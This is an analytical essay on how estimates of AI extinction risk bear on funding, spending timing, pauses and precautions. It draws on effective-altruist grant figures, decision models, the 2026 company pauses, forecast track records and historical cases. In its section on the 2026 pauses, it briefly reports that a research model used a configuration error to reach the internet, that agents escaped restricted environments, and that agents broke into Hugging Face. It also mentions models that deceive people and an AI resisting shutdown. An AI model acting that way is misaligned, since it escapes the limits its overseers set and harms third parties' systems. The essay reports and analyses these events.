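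In his simplest model, each century of human life has a value *v* and a constant risk of extinction *r*. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, counting both this century and the chance of later ones. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*. The benefit is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. For example, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%.

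Work that reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less on a pessimist's estimate of the risk than on an optimist's. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005*v* if the risk is 20% a century and 0.5*v*, 100 times as much, if it is 0.2%. Assuming that future centuries will be better than this one makes reducing the risk more valuable on both estimates, but the increase is larger on the optimist's. If value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* at a risk of 20% and nearly 50,000*v* at 0.2%.

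The most common reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short period of high risk after which the risk falls to a very low level. The table applies the formula in *High risk, low reward* to work that removes a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk falls to 0.1% a century after that period.

| How long the danger lasts | Value if the risk is 2% a century | Value if the risk is 20% a century |
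|---|---|---|
| One century | 2*v* | 20*v* |
| Two centuries | 2*v* | 16*v* |
| Ten centuries | 1.7*v* | 2.8*v* |
| Twenty centuries | 1.4*v* | 0.4*v* |
| For ever | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger ends within a century, a risk ten times as high makes the work ten times as valuable, as most people would expect. If it lasts for 20 centuries, the higher risk makes the work less valuable. Thorstad compares this to a 20% daily chance of death, where somebody who faces it for a weekend should spend a lot on staying alive, but somebody who faces it for a year should enjoy the time they have. The reply also depends on later centuries being very safe. If the risk in each of them is 1% rather than 0.1%, the value of the work when the danger lasts two centuries falls from 16*v* to 1.6*v*.

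Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People usually say the risk is high because technology is so powerful, and it will become more powerful. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser or more united is too vague to support such a large fall in risk. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's model more seriously, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. But the model assumes that consumption causes the danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it.

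However, Thorstad explicitly leaves out the version of the reply that matters most here, that AI itself will end the time of perils. Many people with a high p(doom) expect superintelligent AI within decades. They think it will either destroy humanity or, if people make it safe, protect humanity from most other dangers. A high risk is a strong reason to work on AI if they are right, but not if AI is only the first in a long series of equally serious dangers. The forum donor expected such a series, guessing that even well-behaved AI would speed up the invention of other ways to destroy the world.

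Someone unsure about this can still find the reply persuasive. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If a person gives a 10% chance to two centuries of danger followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, and a 90% chance to danger that never ends, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16*v* on average. Almost all of that value comes from the less likely possibility. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, discusses whether moving into space could end the danger. Moving might protect people from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile AI, because the AI could also travel through space.

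The case for spending money on AI risk depends less on the far future when the risk is high. For people who count only those alive today, the benefit of spending rises in proportion to the risk. The economist Charles Jones argued in 2025 that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk could be justified without counting future generations. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.01% has a much weaker case for spending unless they count future generations.

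A high risk might also weaken people's motivation to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses economic models in which a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay now for a safer future. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. Slemrod applied the same reasoning to saving during the Cold War. This reasoning is about how people will behave, whereas Thorstad is concerned with how much good prevention would do.

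### Where the money goes

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that effective altruist donors and foundations spent roughly $420 million in 2019, with about 44% going to global health, 13% to farm animals and 10% to AI. Individual funders' priorities differ widely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated $34.33 million in 2025. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, calculated that 86% of this, about $29.5 million, went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. But the fund specialises in existential risks, so its 86% can't be compared with the 10% for the whole movement.

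Coefficient Giving is much larger and funds a wider range of causes. It had directed more than $4 billion in grants by mid-2025, and early that year it offered $40 million for technical AI safety research. Under its policy of "worldview diversification", it gives substantial amounts to causes that matter on different plausible moral views, instead of putting everything into the one that looks best. Jeremy Klemin reported in its newsletter that it had more than doubled its economic growth team and had looked into funding work on hepatitis D.

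80,000 Hours shifted more sharply toward AI in March 2025, when it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. It did so because it thought such AI might come within years. It kept its existing articles on other problems but planned to put most of its new work into AI.

Even after these changes, AI safety is a small field. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a platform that funds AI safety projects, put spending on safety at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions on AI itself. Nonprofits spend about $10 billion a year on climate change. A donor can therefore think both that effective altruists give too large a share of their money to AI safety and that the world gives too little. The forum donor, who works part-time on AI risk, held both views.

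### A model for dividing a budget

Effective altruists often choose a cause, then look for the best projects within it. Rethink Priorities (2026), a research nonprofit, estimates that in 2025 only 2% of the movement's research into priorities compared projects across causes. In May 2026 the nonprofit launched a fund that makes such comparisons and splits donations among eight other funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

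Its model uses 14 "worldviews", each a set of assumptions about such things as how much animals and the far future count and how much risk is acceptable. The model scores each of the eight funds under each worldview. It then divides an imaginary $200 million among the funds in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as the fund receives more money. Moral philosophers disagree about how to combine worldviews, so the team combines them in nine ways and takes a weighted average of the results.

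The model accounts for beliefs about AI partly by discounting other causes. If a worldview gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe soon, the model cuts the scores of funds that don't work on AI by 20%, because the catastrophe could wipe out their benefits. This modest cut can change the order of two funds only if their scores were already close. Marcus Davis, the nonprofit's chief executive, has called the basis for the discount shaky.

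The weight given to the distant future can make a much bigger difference. In reply to a question, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities confirmed that funds that reduce existential risk get very large scores if outcomes more than 500 years away are given almost any meaningful weight. Some of the 14 worldviews give those outcomes no weight, so the distant future doesn't determine the whole allocation. Some of these funds may also get no money under a worldview that values the distant future but is very averse to risk, since a project that accidentally made extinction more likely would be disastrous.

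Nick Laing, a reader, worried that the team's backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, with nobody especially interested in global health. Davis disputed this description of the staff and asked critics to identify specific inputs that were wrong. Both have a point. A published assumption is easier to challenge than a hunch, but when a model needs hundreds of judgements, bias can enter at many points and be hard to spot. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from organisations that run some of the funds it recommends.

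The fund is still tiny. It distributed a little over $700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*. Its main value so far is showing donors which assumptions their choices depend on.

### Displaced money and new money

AI's share of the movement's spending isn't enough to tell whether AI has taken money from other causes. If total spending grew from $420 million to $1 billion while AI's share rose from 10% to 30%, funding for all other causes combined would still rise from $378 million to $700 million. Those causes might have received more without the fear of AI, and the same is true of work on AI's present harms.

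A donor who stops buying bed nets to pay for AI safety has clearly taken money from another cause. Tallinn's donations seem different, because concern about AI helped to make him a major donor. But AI safety may have displaced other causes within his fund. JuanGarcia's impression is that the fund used to support a wider range of work, including reducing the risk of nuclear war and preparing for other global disasters. So AI safety may be competing for money more with work on other existential risks than with work on malaria.

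The displacement is easier to see at 80,000 Hours, because someone who spends a week writing about AI can't spend it writing about factory farming. People who might have been steered towards work on farm animals or global health may now hear mostly about AI. This could hurt those causes more than any change in donations, though it is harder to measure.

The AI industry's success could also bring money to other causes, though this would not be an effect of believing that AI will cause human extinction. Many people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give some of their wealth away. Jeff Kaufman, who urges donors to give now, expects Anthropic's stock-market listing, perhaps around June 2027, to release billions of dollars in donations from people influenced by effective altruism. Some of them care about malaria or animals.

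To measure displacement, researchers would have to follow the same donors over time and record what they gave to before AI became a priority. Without those records, researchers can conclude only that some staff time and some funding for other existential risks have moved to AI. There is little evidence that global health has lost money on a large scale.

### Spending now or later

Funders also have to decide when to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that human-level AI goes well. The funder can buy research, buy influence over how companies develop AI, or invest the money and spend it later. Research may become outdated, and influence may become more expensive as others compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so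 spending may appear to achieve little until the funder reaches the steep part.

Under the best plan, the funder would spend 5% to 35% of its capital each year during the 2020s, while the community was spending at most about 3%. The table gives the yearly averages, with a range where the source contains more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | AI likely by 2030 | AI likely by 2040 | AI likely by 2050 |
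|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

A funder who expects AI in 2050 should spend slowly, even if they think it will probably cause extinction, because they have time to invest first. The best spending plan was 39% better than spending 4% a year when AI was likely by 2030 and the problem was of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better when AI was likely by 2050 and the problem was hard.

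A later extension of the model estimated how much a funder gains by correcting a confident mistake about AI timelines. The correction raised the chance of success by roughly 20% to 40% in relative terms, whether the funder had expected AI too soon or too late. Changing the funder's confidence by less than ten percentage points made hardly any difference, so funders don't need a precise date.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. A reader of the forum's copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2%-a-year allowance for other catastrophes was far too high, and a lower figure would favour slower spending. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, an earlier and simpler model, recommended spending only about 3% a year near the expected date of human-level AI, and no more than 5% even with short timelines. One reason for the difference is that the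 simpler model counts money left over after AI arrives as valuable, since donors could use it for other good things, while Cook and Corlouer model a funder who cares only about making AI go well.

Their model also assumed that the community's capital would keep growing, by 5% a year even in the "highly pessimistic" case. They published it on 24 October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt less than three weeks later. Funders who plan to give later should allow for the possibility that the money won't be there.

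The newest argument for waiting comes from people who expect AI to advance very quickly. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson suggest that investments could grow 10 to 100 times over as AI transforms the economy. Large donors could then spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when they could pay for AI systems to do research without spending months hiring people. MacAskill and Davidson accept that the case is much weaker for small donors. Donors might also change their values while they wait, and MacAskill worries that some lessons about giving well may take years to learn, even with plenty of AI labour.

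MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget by the end of 2029. Manifund favoured 30% to 50%, and Carol N (2026) replied on its behalf in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Carol N pointed out that other future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow too. In her example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits and the money grows tenfold, the resulting $10 billion may be only 1% of the trillion dollars given that year. Early donations also give new organisations time to learn and earn trust. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that some political opportunities will soon close, because politicians are forming their views on AI now.

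Waiting to donate can make sense even if the chance of extinction is high. If an investment grows tenfold but there is a 50% chance that everyone dies before the donor can spend it, each dollar saved is still worth five dollars on average. The stronger objection is that money saved until after the danger can't help prevent it. Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers" for this reason. He thinks by the time the money is available, people will either have already lost or be doing so well that funding is plentiful.

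Carol N suggested that MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree partly about their goals. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are vastly better than others, so money could still do a lot of good after the danger of extinction has passed. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction has more reason to spend early.

Some work also has to start early because it takes so long. A reader of Carol N's post gave the example of learning to grow food under nuclear winter conditions. Timing matters for safety research too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that knowledge gained early protects people for longer but becomes less useful as AI systems change. In one worked example, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if it begins when AI can take over programming, and starting later does no better. Those percentages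 depend on the model's assumptions, so they are more useful for comparing start dates than for estimating the risk.

Donors can fund work that would help if AI arrives soon as well as work that would help if it arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that detailed plans using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon, while building up the AI safety field in China is more valuable if it arrives later. Money spent on the detailed plans isn't necessarily wasted if AI takes longer than expected, because researchers trained through that work can move on to other problems.

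## When an over-estimate of the risk leads to a worse plan

A donor who misjudges the risk can give to something else next year, but governments and AI companies make decisions that are harder to reverse, such as whether to stop training a model or pass a law. In both cases, over-estimating the risk does harm only if it changes what people do.

### When an error changes the decision

Suppose a precaution uses 1 unit of resources and halves the probability of a disaster that would destroy 20 units. The precaution is worth taking if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the resources it uses. If *p* is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, this means *p* × 0.5 × 20 > 1, so *p* must be above 10%.

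| Probability the evidence warrants | Probability people believe | Do they take the precaution? | Expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | Yes | None |
| 5% | 15% | Yes | 0.5 |
| 15% | 5% | No | 0.5 |
| 60% | 5% | No | 5 |

Mistaking a 5% risk for 15% is a smaller error than mistaking 15% for 60%, but it does more harm because it leads people to spend 1 on a precaution worth 0.5. People would take the precaution at 15% anyway, so believing 60% doesn't change what they do.

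With this precaution, an over-estimate can never waste more than 1, while an under-estimate can lose as much as 9 if the disaster is certain. That is a good argument for cheap precautions, but it gets weaker when people can choose between a mild precaution and a drastic one. Suppose a second precaution costs 4 and removes 90% of the risk. It beats the first only if the probability is above 37.5%. People who believe 60% will choose it, and if 15% is right, they will be 1.3 worse off than if they had done nothing. The mild precaution would have left them 0.5 better off, so the error in the first row, which was harmless when there was only one precaution, now loses them 1.8.

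Extinction would be an enormous loss, but delaying AI to prevent it could also lead to deaths. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a one-year delay means that 5 million people die whom AI would have saved, and that it removes 5% of the extinction risk. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay saves lives on balance if the risk is above 1.25%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% should both support it. But if a rival country would carry on regardless, so that the delay removes only 0.1% of the risk, the threshold rises to 62.5% and only the second person should support it. People who argue about p(doom) may therefore do better to argue about how much a delay would reduce the risk.

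### Short timelines and gambles

A very high estimate can also make people prefer a gamble to a safer plan. Suppose governments could respond to AI by slowly building up an inspectorate and negotiating treaties. Because they have little time, this plan has only a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, but it does no harm. Or they could gamble, for example by rushing to build a powerful AI that could police all the others. The gamble has a 30% chance of preventing the catastrophe, but if humanity would have survived anyway, it has a 10% chance of causing one.

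| Plan | Chance of survival if the risk is 10% | Chance of survival if the risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90% | 10% |
| Slow institution-building, with little time | 91% | 19% |
| The gamble | 84% | 36% |
| Slow institution-building, with enough time | 95% | 55% |

If time is short, the gamble is better than the slow plan only when the risk is above one in three, so the slow plan is better at 10% and the gamble is better at 90%. People who believe the risk is 90% when it is really 10% will choose the gamble and leave humanity less likely to survive than if they had done nothing. In the last row, governments have another 15 years, which raises the slow plan's chance of preventing a catastrophe to 50% and makes it better than the gamble at any level of risk. A person with a p(doom) of 90% and long timelines therefore has no reason to gamble, and being wrong about the date can do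 as much damage as being wrong about the probability.

Pessimists also have less reason to check a drastic plan for side effects. If the gamble's chance of causing a catastrophe is 50% rather than 10%, the chance of survival falls from 84% to 48% for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, but only from 36% to 32% for someone who puts it at 90%. Similar reasoning makes ordinary rules seem dispensable to people who think everyone is about to die.

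Some plans can be adopted quickly without much of a gamble. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI companies should adopt safety practices before anyone can fully justify them, because research could easily take decades to mature. His example is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach a certain level of capability. Karnofsky accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But a company can revise a vague commitment every few months, which nobody could easily do with an AI built to police all the others. The company therefore loses little if the first version is wrong, and the approach makes sense whether someone puts the risk at 5% or 60%.

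### Did fear of AI speed up AI?

The leading AI companies may be the biggest gamble that fear of AI has encouraged. DeepMind's founders mainly wanted to "solve intelligence" and use it to solve other problems, but one of them, Shane Legg, was also worried about AI. In 2011 he called it his number one risk for the century and put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". According to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an early investor. Yudkowsky had at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligent AI, and only later came to think it would probably kill everyone.

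Fear of AI played a clearer part in the founding of OpenAI. Early in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk to say that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google developed it first. They launched OpenAI in December.

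Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says they hoped to make AI less dangerous overall by building it carefully and publishing safety methods that rivals could copy. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works partly through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

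In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious motive to tease a critic, but Hagey's account supports the claim about DeepMind, and Yudkowsky himself thinks OpenAI's launch did terrible damage to humanity's chances of survival.

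It is less clear that AI would have advanced much more slowly without them. Google had its own AI research team by 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a program that Ilya Sutskever helped to create, recognised objects in images far better than earlier software, and large companies started competing for people who could do such work. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But Altman recalled in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that AGI was so far from the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. If that is right, few others would have started a company to build it that year. Fearful people probably brought powerful AI forward by some years, but it is not possible to know how many.

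They may also have made the companies more careful than their replacements would have been. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked together on training AI with human feedback, partly as a safety method, and published an influential paper on it in 2017. The method later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use, which intensified the race.

None of this would be a harm from over-estimating the risk. If AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, the founders' fears led to a useful technology arriving sooner. The acceleration is a disaster only if the danger is real, because it leaves people less time to prepare. People who are right about the danger can also choose a bad plan if they think they can build AI more safely than others.

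### The pauses of 2026

The AI companies took several precautions in 2026 that delayed their work. In August OpenAI took a two-week break from one stage of training for models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after fixing the weaknesses. At some point it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according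 to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help improve future ones. It used the delay to move staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

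Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could support all of this. Suppose a pause costs a company and its customers $2 billion and cuts by a quarter the chance that its agents do $200 billion of damage to other people's computers. The pause is worthwhile if the chance without it is above 4%. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, so 4% might not seem high. A company also has to consider lawsuits, regulators and customers who worry about being attacked themselves.

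The belief in a larger danger probably still mattered. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic called for the option to pause. A few days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher proposed an international body that could slow down AI development (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, 2026). In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One was the attack, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

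Amodei had worried about the risks for years, but he argues in the essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the safety of that year's models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study. Amodei thinks a pause has therefore become more effective, which in the threshold model means it can be worth its drawbacks even for someone whose estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

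The belief also affects how people interpret an incident. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary tool might have fixed the software and moved on. Amodei saw the attack as a rehearsal for something worse, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

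Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that belief played a part, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. But Anthropic had gone public that month, and a reputation for safety may be worth money to a newly listed company. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had already pointed out in the autumn that AI companies were calling for a slower pace while raising capital to build more capable systems. David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation. The journalist Reed Albergotti, who had covered companies for years, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". They could be sincere and still have commercial motives, though postponing a model would be an expensive way to advertise.

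OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company hasn't put a figure on that cost, so outsiders can't calculate how likely a disaster would have to be to justify the pause. But the pauses were short and uncovered real faults, so they are easy to defend even if OpenAI and Anthropic over-estimate the chance of extinction.

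A complete halt would be harder to justify if the estimated risk were low. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations to reach the decisive level once it starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry would add 12 to 18 months if nobody made progress during them. In practice they would add less, because staff could keep working with older models.

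Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman also says that pacing doesn't mean stopping. But Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI couldn't be safe, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. So they too would stop if they thought the risk was high enough, though neither has given a number for how high. They disagree with Häggström partly about whether the risk is already that high, and partly about whether a halt in one country would work.

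### Which forecasts can people check?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the people who make such forecasts also predict other things, including how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

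Experts and superforecasters both under-estimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI achieved on four tests, and superforecasters 9.7%. For one of those results, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and the fair ratio may be nearer to 2 or 3 to 1.

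Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and both were too hopeful about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that assumed existing trends would continue.

Forecasters who worry about extinction did reasonably well in a later survey. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their median forecasts were somewhat too high for a programming test (88% against an actual 80.9%) and much too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They also expected three leading AI companies to have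 combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

These errors don't suggest that worried people always exaggerate. One forecaster, who scored her own survey answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also slightly over-estimated the test results and greatly under-estimated revenue. The group did over-estimate public alarm. Its median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

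*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast from people with a high p(doom), and it has predicted faster progress than has happened so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI scored 74.5% on a programming test by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. But OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The overall estimate rises to 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories.

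By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, AI would be able to replace a company's human programmers by about the middle of 2027. The team also admitted some wrong predictions that a single percentage can't capture. For example, in the scenario the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and nothing like that seemed to have happened.

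The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. Its timelines lengthened during 2025, but in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anthropic has been bolder, predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6% and tried to define the prediction precisely enough to check whether it came true. It still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction.

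Other forecasters have also moved towards short timelines. In 2020 users of Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, expected general AI in about 50 years. By early 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, their median forecast was 2031. This shift counts against anyone who dismissed short timelines as absurd in 2020, but it doesn't show that the new forecasts are right. The users may have overreacted to ChatGPT.

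A forecaster can be right about AI progress and wrong about the risk of extinction. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The first thinks such an AI would have a 50% chance of having aims that conflict with human survival and, if it did, a 50% chance of being able to overpower everyone. That puts the risk of extinction at about 22%. The second puts both chances at 5%, which gives about 0.2%. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, both will have been equally right about its arrival, even though their estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold.

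The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on existential risk. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Short-term errors, such as *AI 2027* running late or superforecasters failing to predict AI's mathematics medal, are therefore weak evidence about how great the danger is.

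Questions about how AI behaves would be more useful, because the two forecasters disagree about that. Amodei's worry from September 2026 is close to a question of this kind. If no group of agents is anywhere near able to take over the internet by September 2027, he will have expected that ability too soon. A better question might be whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will keep control of computers for a month while its developer is trying to shut it down. The second forecaster should find that much less likely than the first, and both will very probably be alive to see the answer.

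### Vaccines, sterilisation and the year 2000

People have sometimes acted on a warning of a disaster that didn't arrive. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected perhaps 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. No pandemic followed, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The vaccine is thought to have caused just under one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in total, and a few dozen deaths at most.

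Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the decision for the US government in 1978, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%. Even a 2% chance may have made vaccination better than doing nothing. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 116,000 Americans, so a 2% chance of a repeat means about 2,300 expected deaths. Preventing a tenth of those deaths would have saved more people than the vaccine killed.

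The better criticism is that the government had a third choice. It could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus turned up somewhere else, as one of its advisers suggested. But others thought flu would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. The case for vaccinating everybody at once was much stronger if the risk was 20% than if it was 2%, so it was a serious mistake not to give those numbers to the people deciding.

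Fear of overpopulation did far more harm. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill millions that decade, but food production grew faster than the world's population. Alarm about population also helped governments justify coercion. During India's Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, officials sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, nearly twice the target. Many had little choice, because officials could withhold wages, licences or rations from anyone who refused. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations.

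Ehrlich's forecast was only one cause of the forced sterilisations in India. The country already had a sterilisation programme, and local officials had quotas to meet. Even an accurate forecast of famine would not have justified forcing anyone to have an operation, since governments could offer contraception and help farmers to grow more food. The alarm made a brutal plan look necessary, and the plan harmed people who had not made the forecast.

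The repairs to computers before the year 2000 cost far more, with one common estimate at $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Critics point out that Italy and some other countries did much less and had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that American and British suppliers had already made to products everyone used. Some faults still got through, including one in a Sheffield hospital computer that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so that more than 150 of them received wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome. Repairing the systems that ran banks and power stations was probably worth the money. It is more doubtful that companies also needed to replace so much harmless equipment, and an exaggerated fear could have led them to do so.

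Under-estimates can be just as expensive. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO, a Japanese electricity company, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which had protection against waves of about 6 metres. Executives doubted the calculation and asked for more research instead of building a sea wall, which would have cost tens of billions of yen. In March 2011 a tsunami nearly that high flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. The government has since put the cost at more than 20 trillion yen. If a 50-billion-yen wall had an even chance of preventing such a loss, it was worth building at a probability of only 0.5%. (The wall might have taken four years, and so come too late, but TEPCO could have made the rooms that held its emergency generators watertight much sooner.)

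People usually choose cases like these to suit a conclusion they have already reached. Someone who thinks fear of AI is hysterical will mention Ehrlich and the swine flu vaccine, while someone who shares the fear will mention Fukushima. Both will overlook precautions that worked and warnings that people were right to ignore, because few people write about them. A fairer test would list every warning of disaster that official advisers gave in some period, with the probability they stated, and then look up what happened and what the precautions cost. Even that list would be of limited use for AI, since it couldn't include a warning of human extinction that came true.
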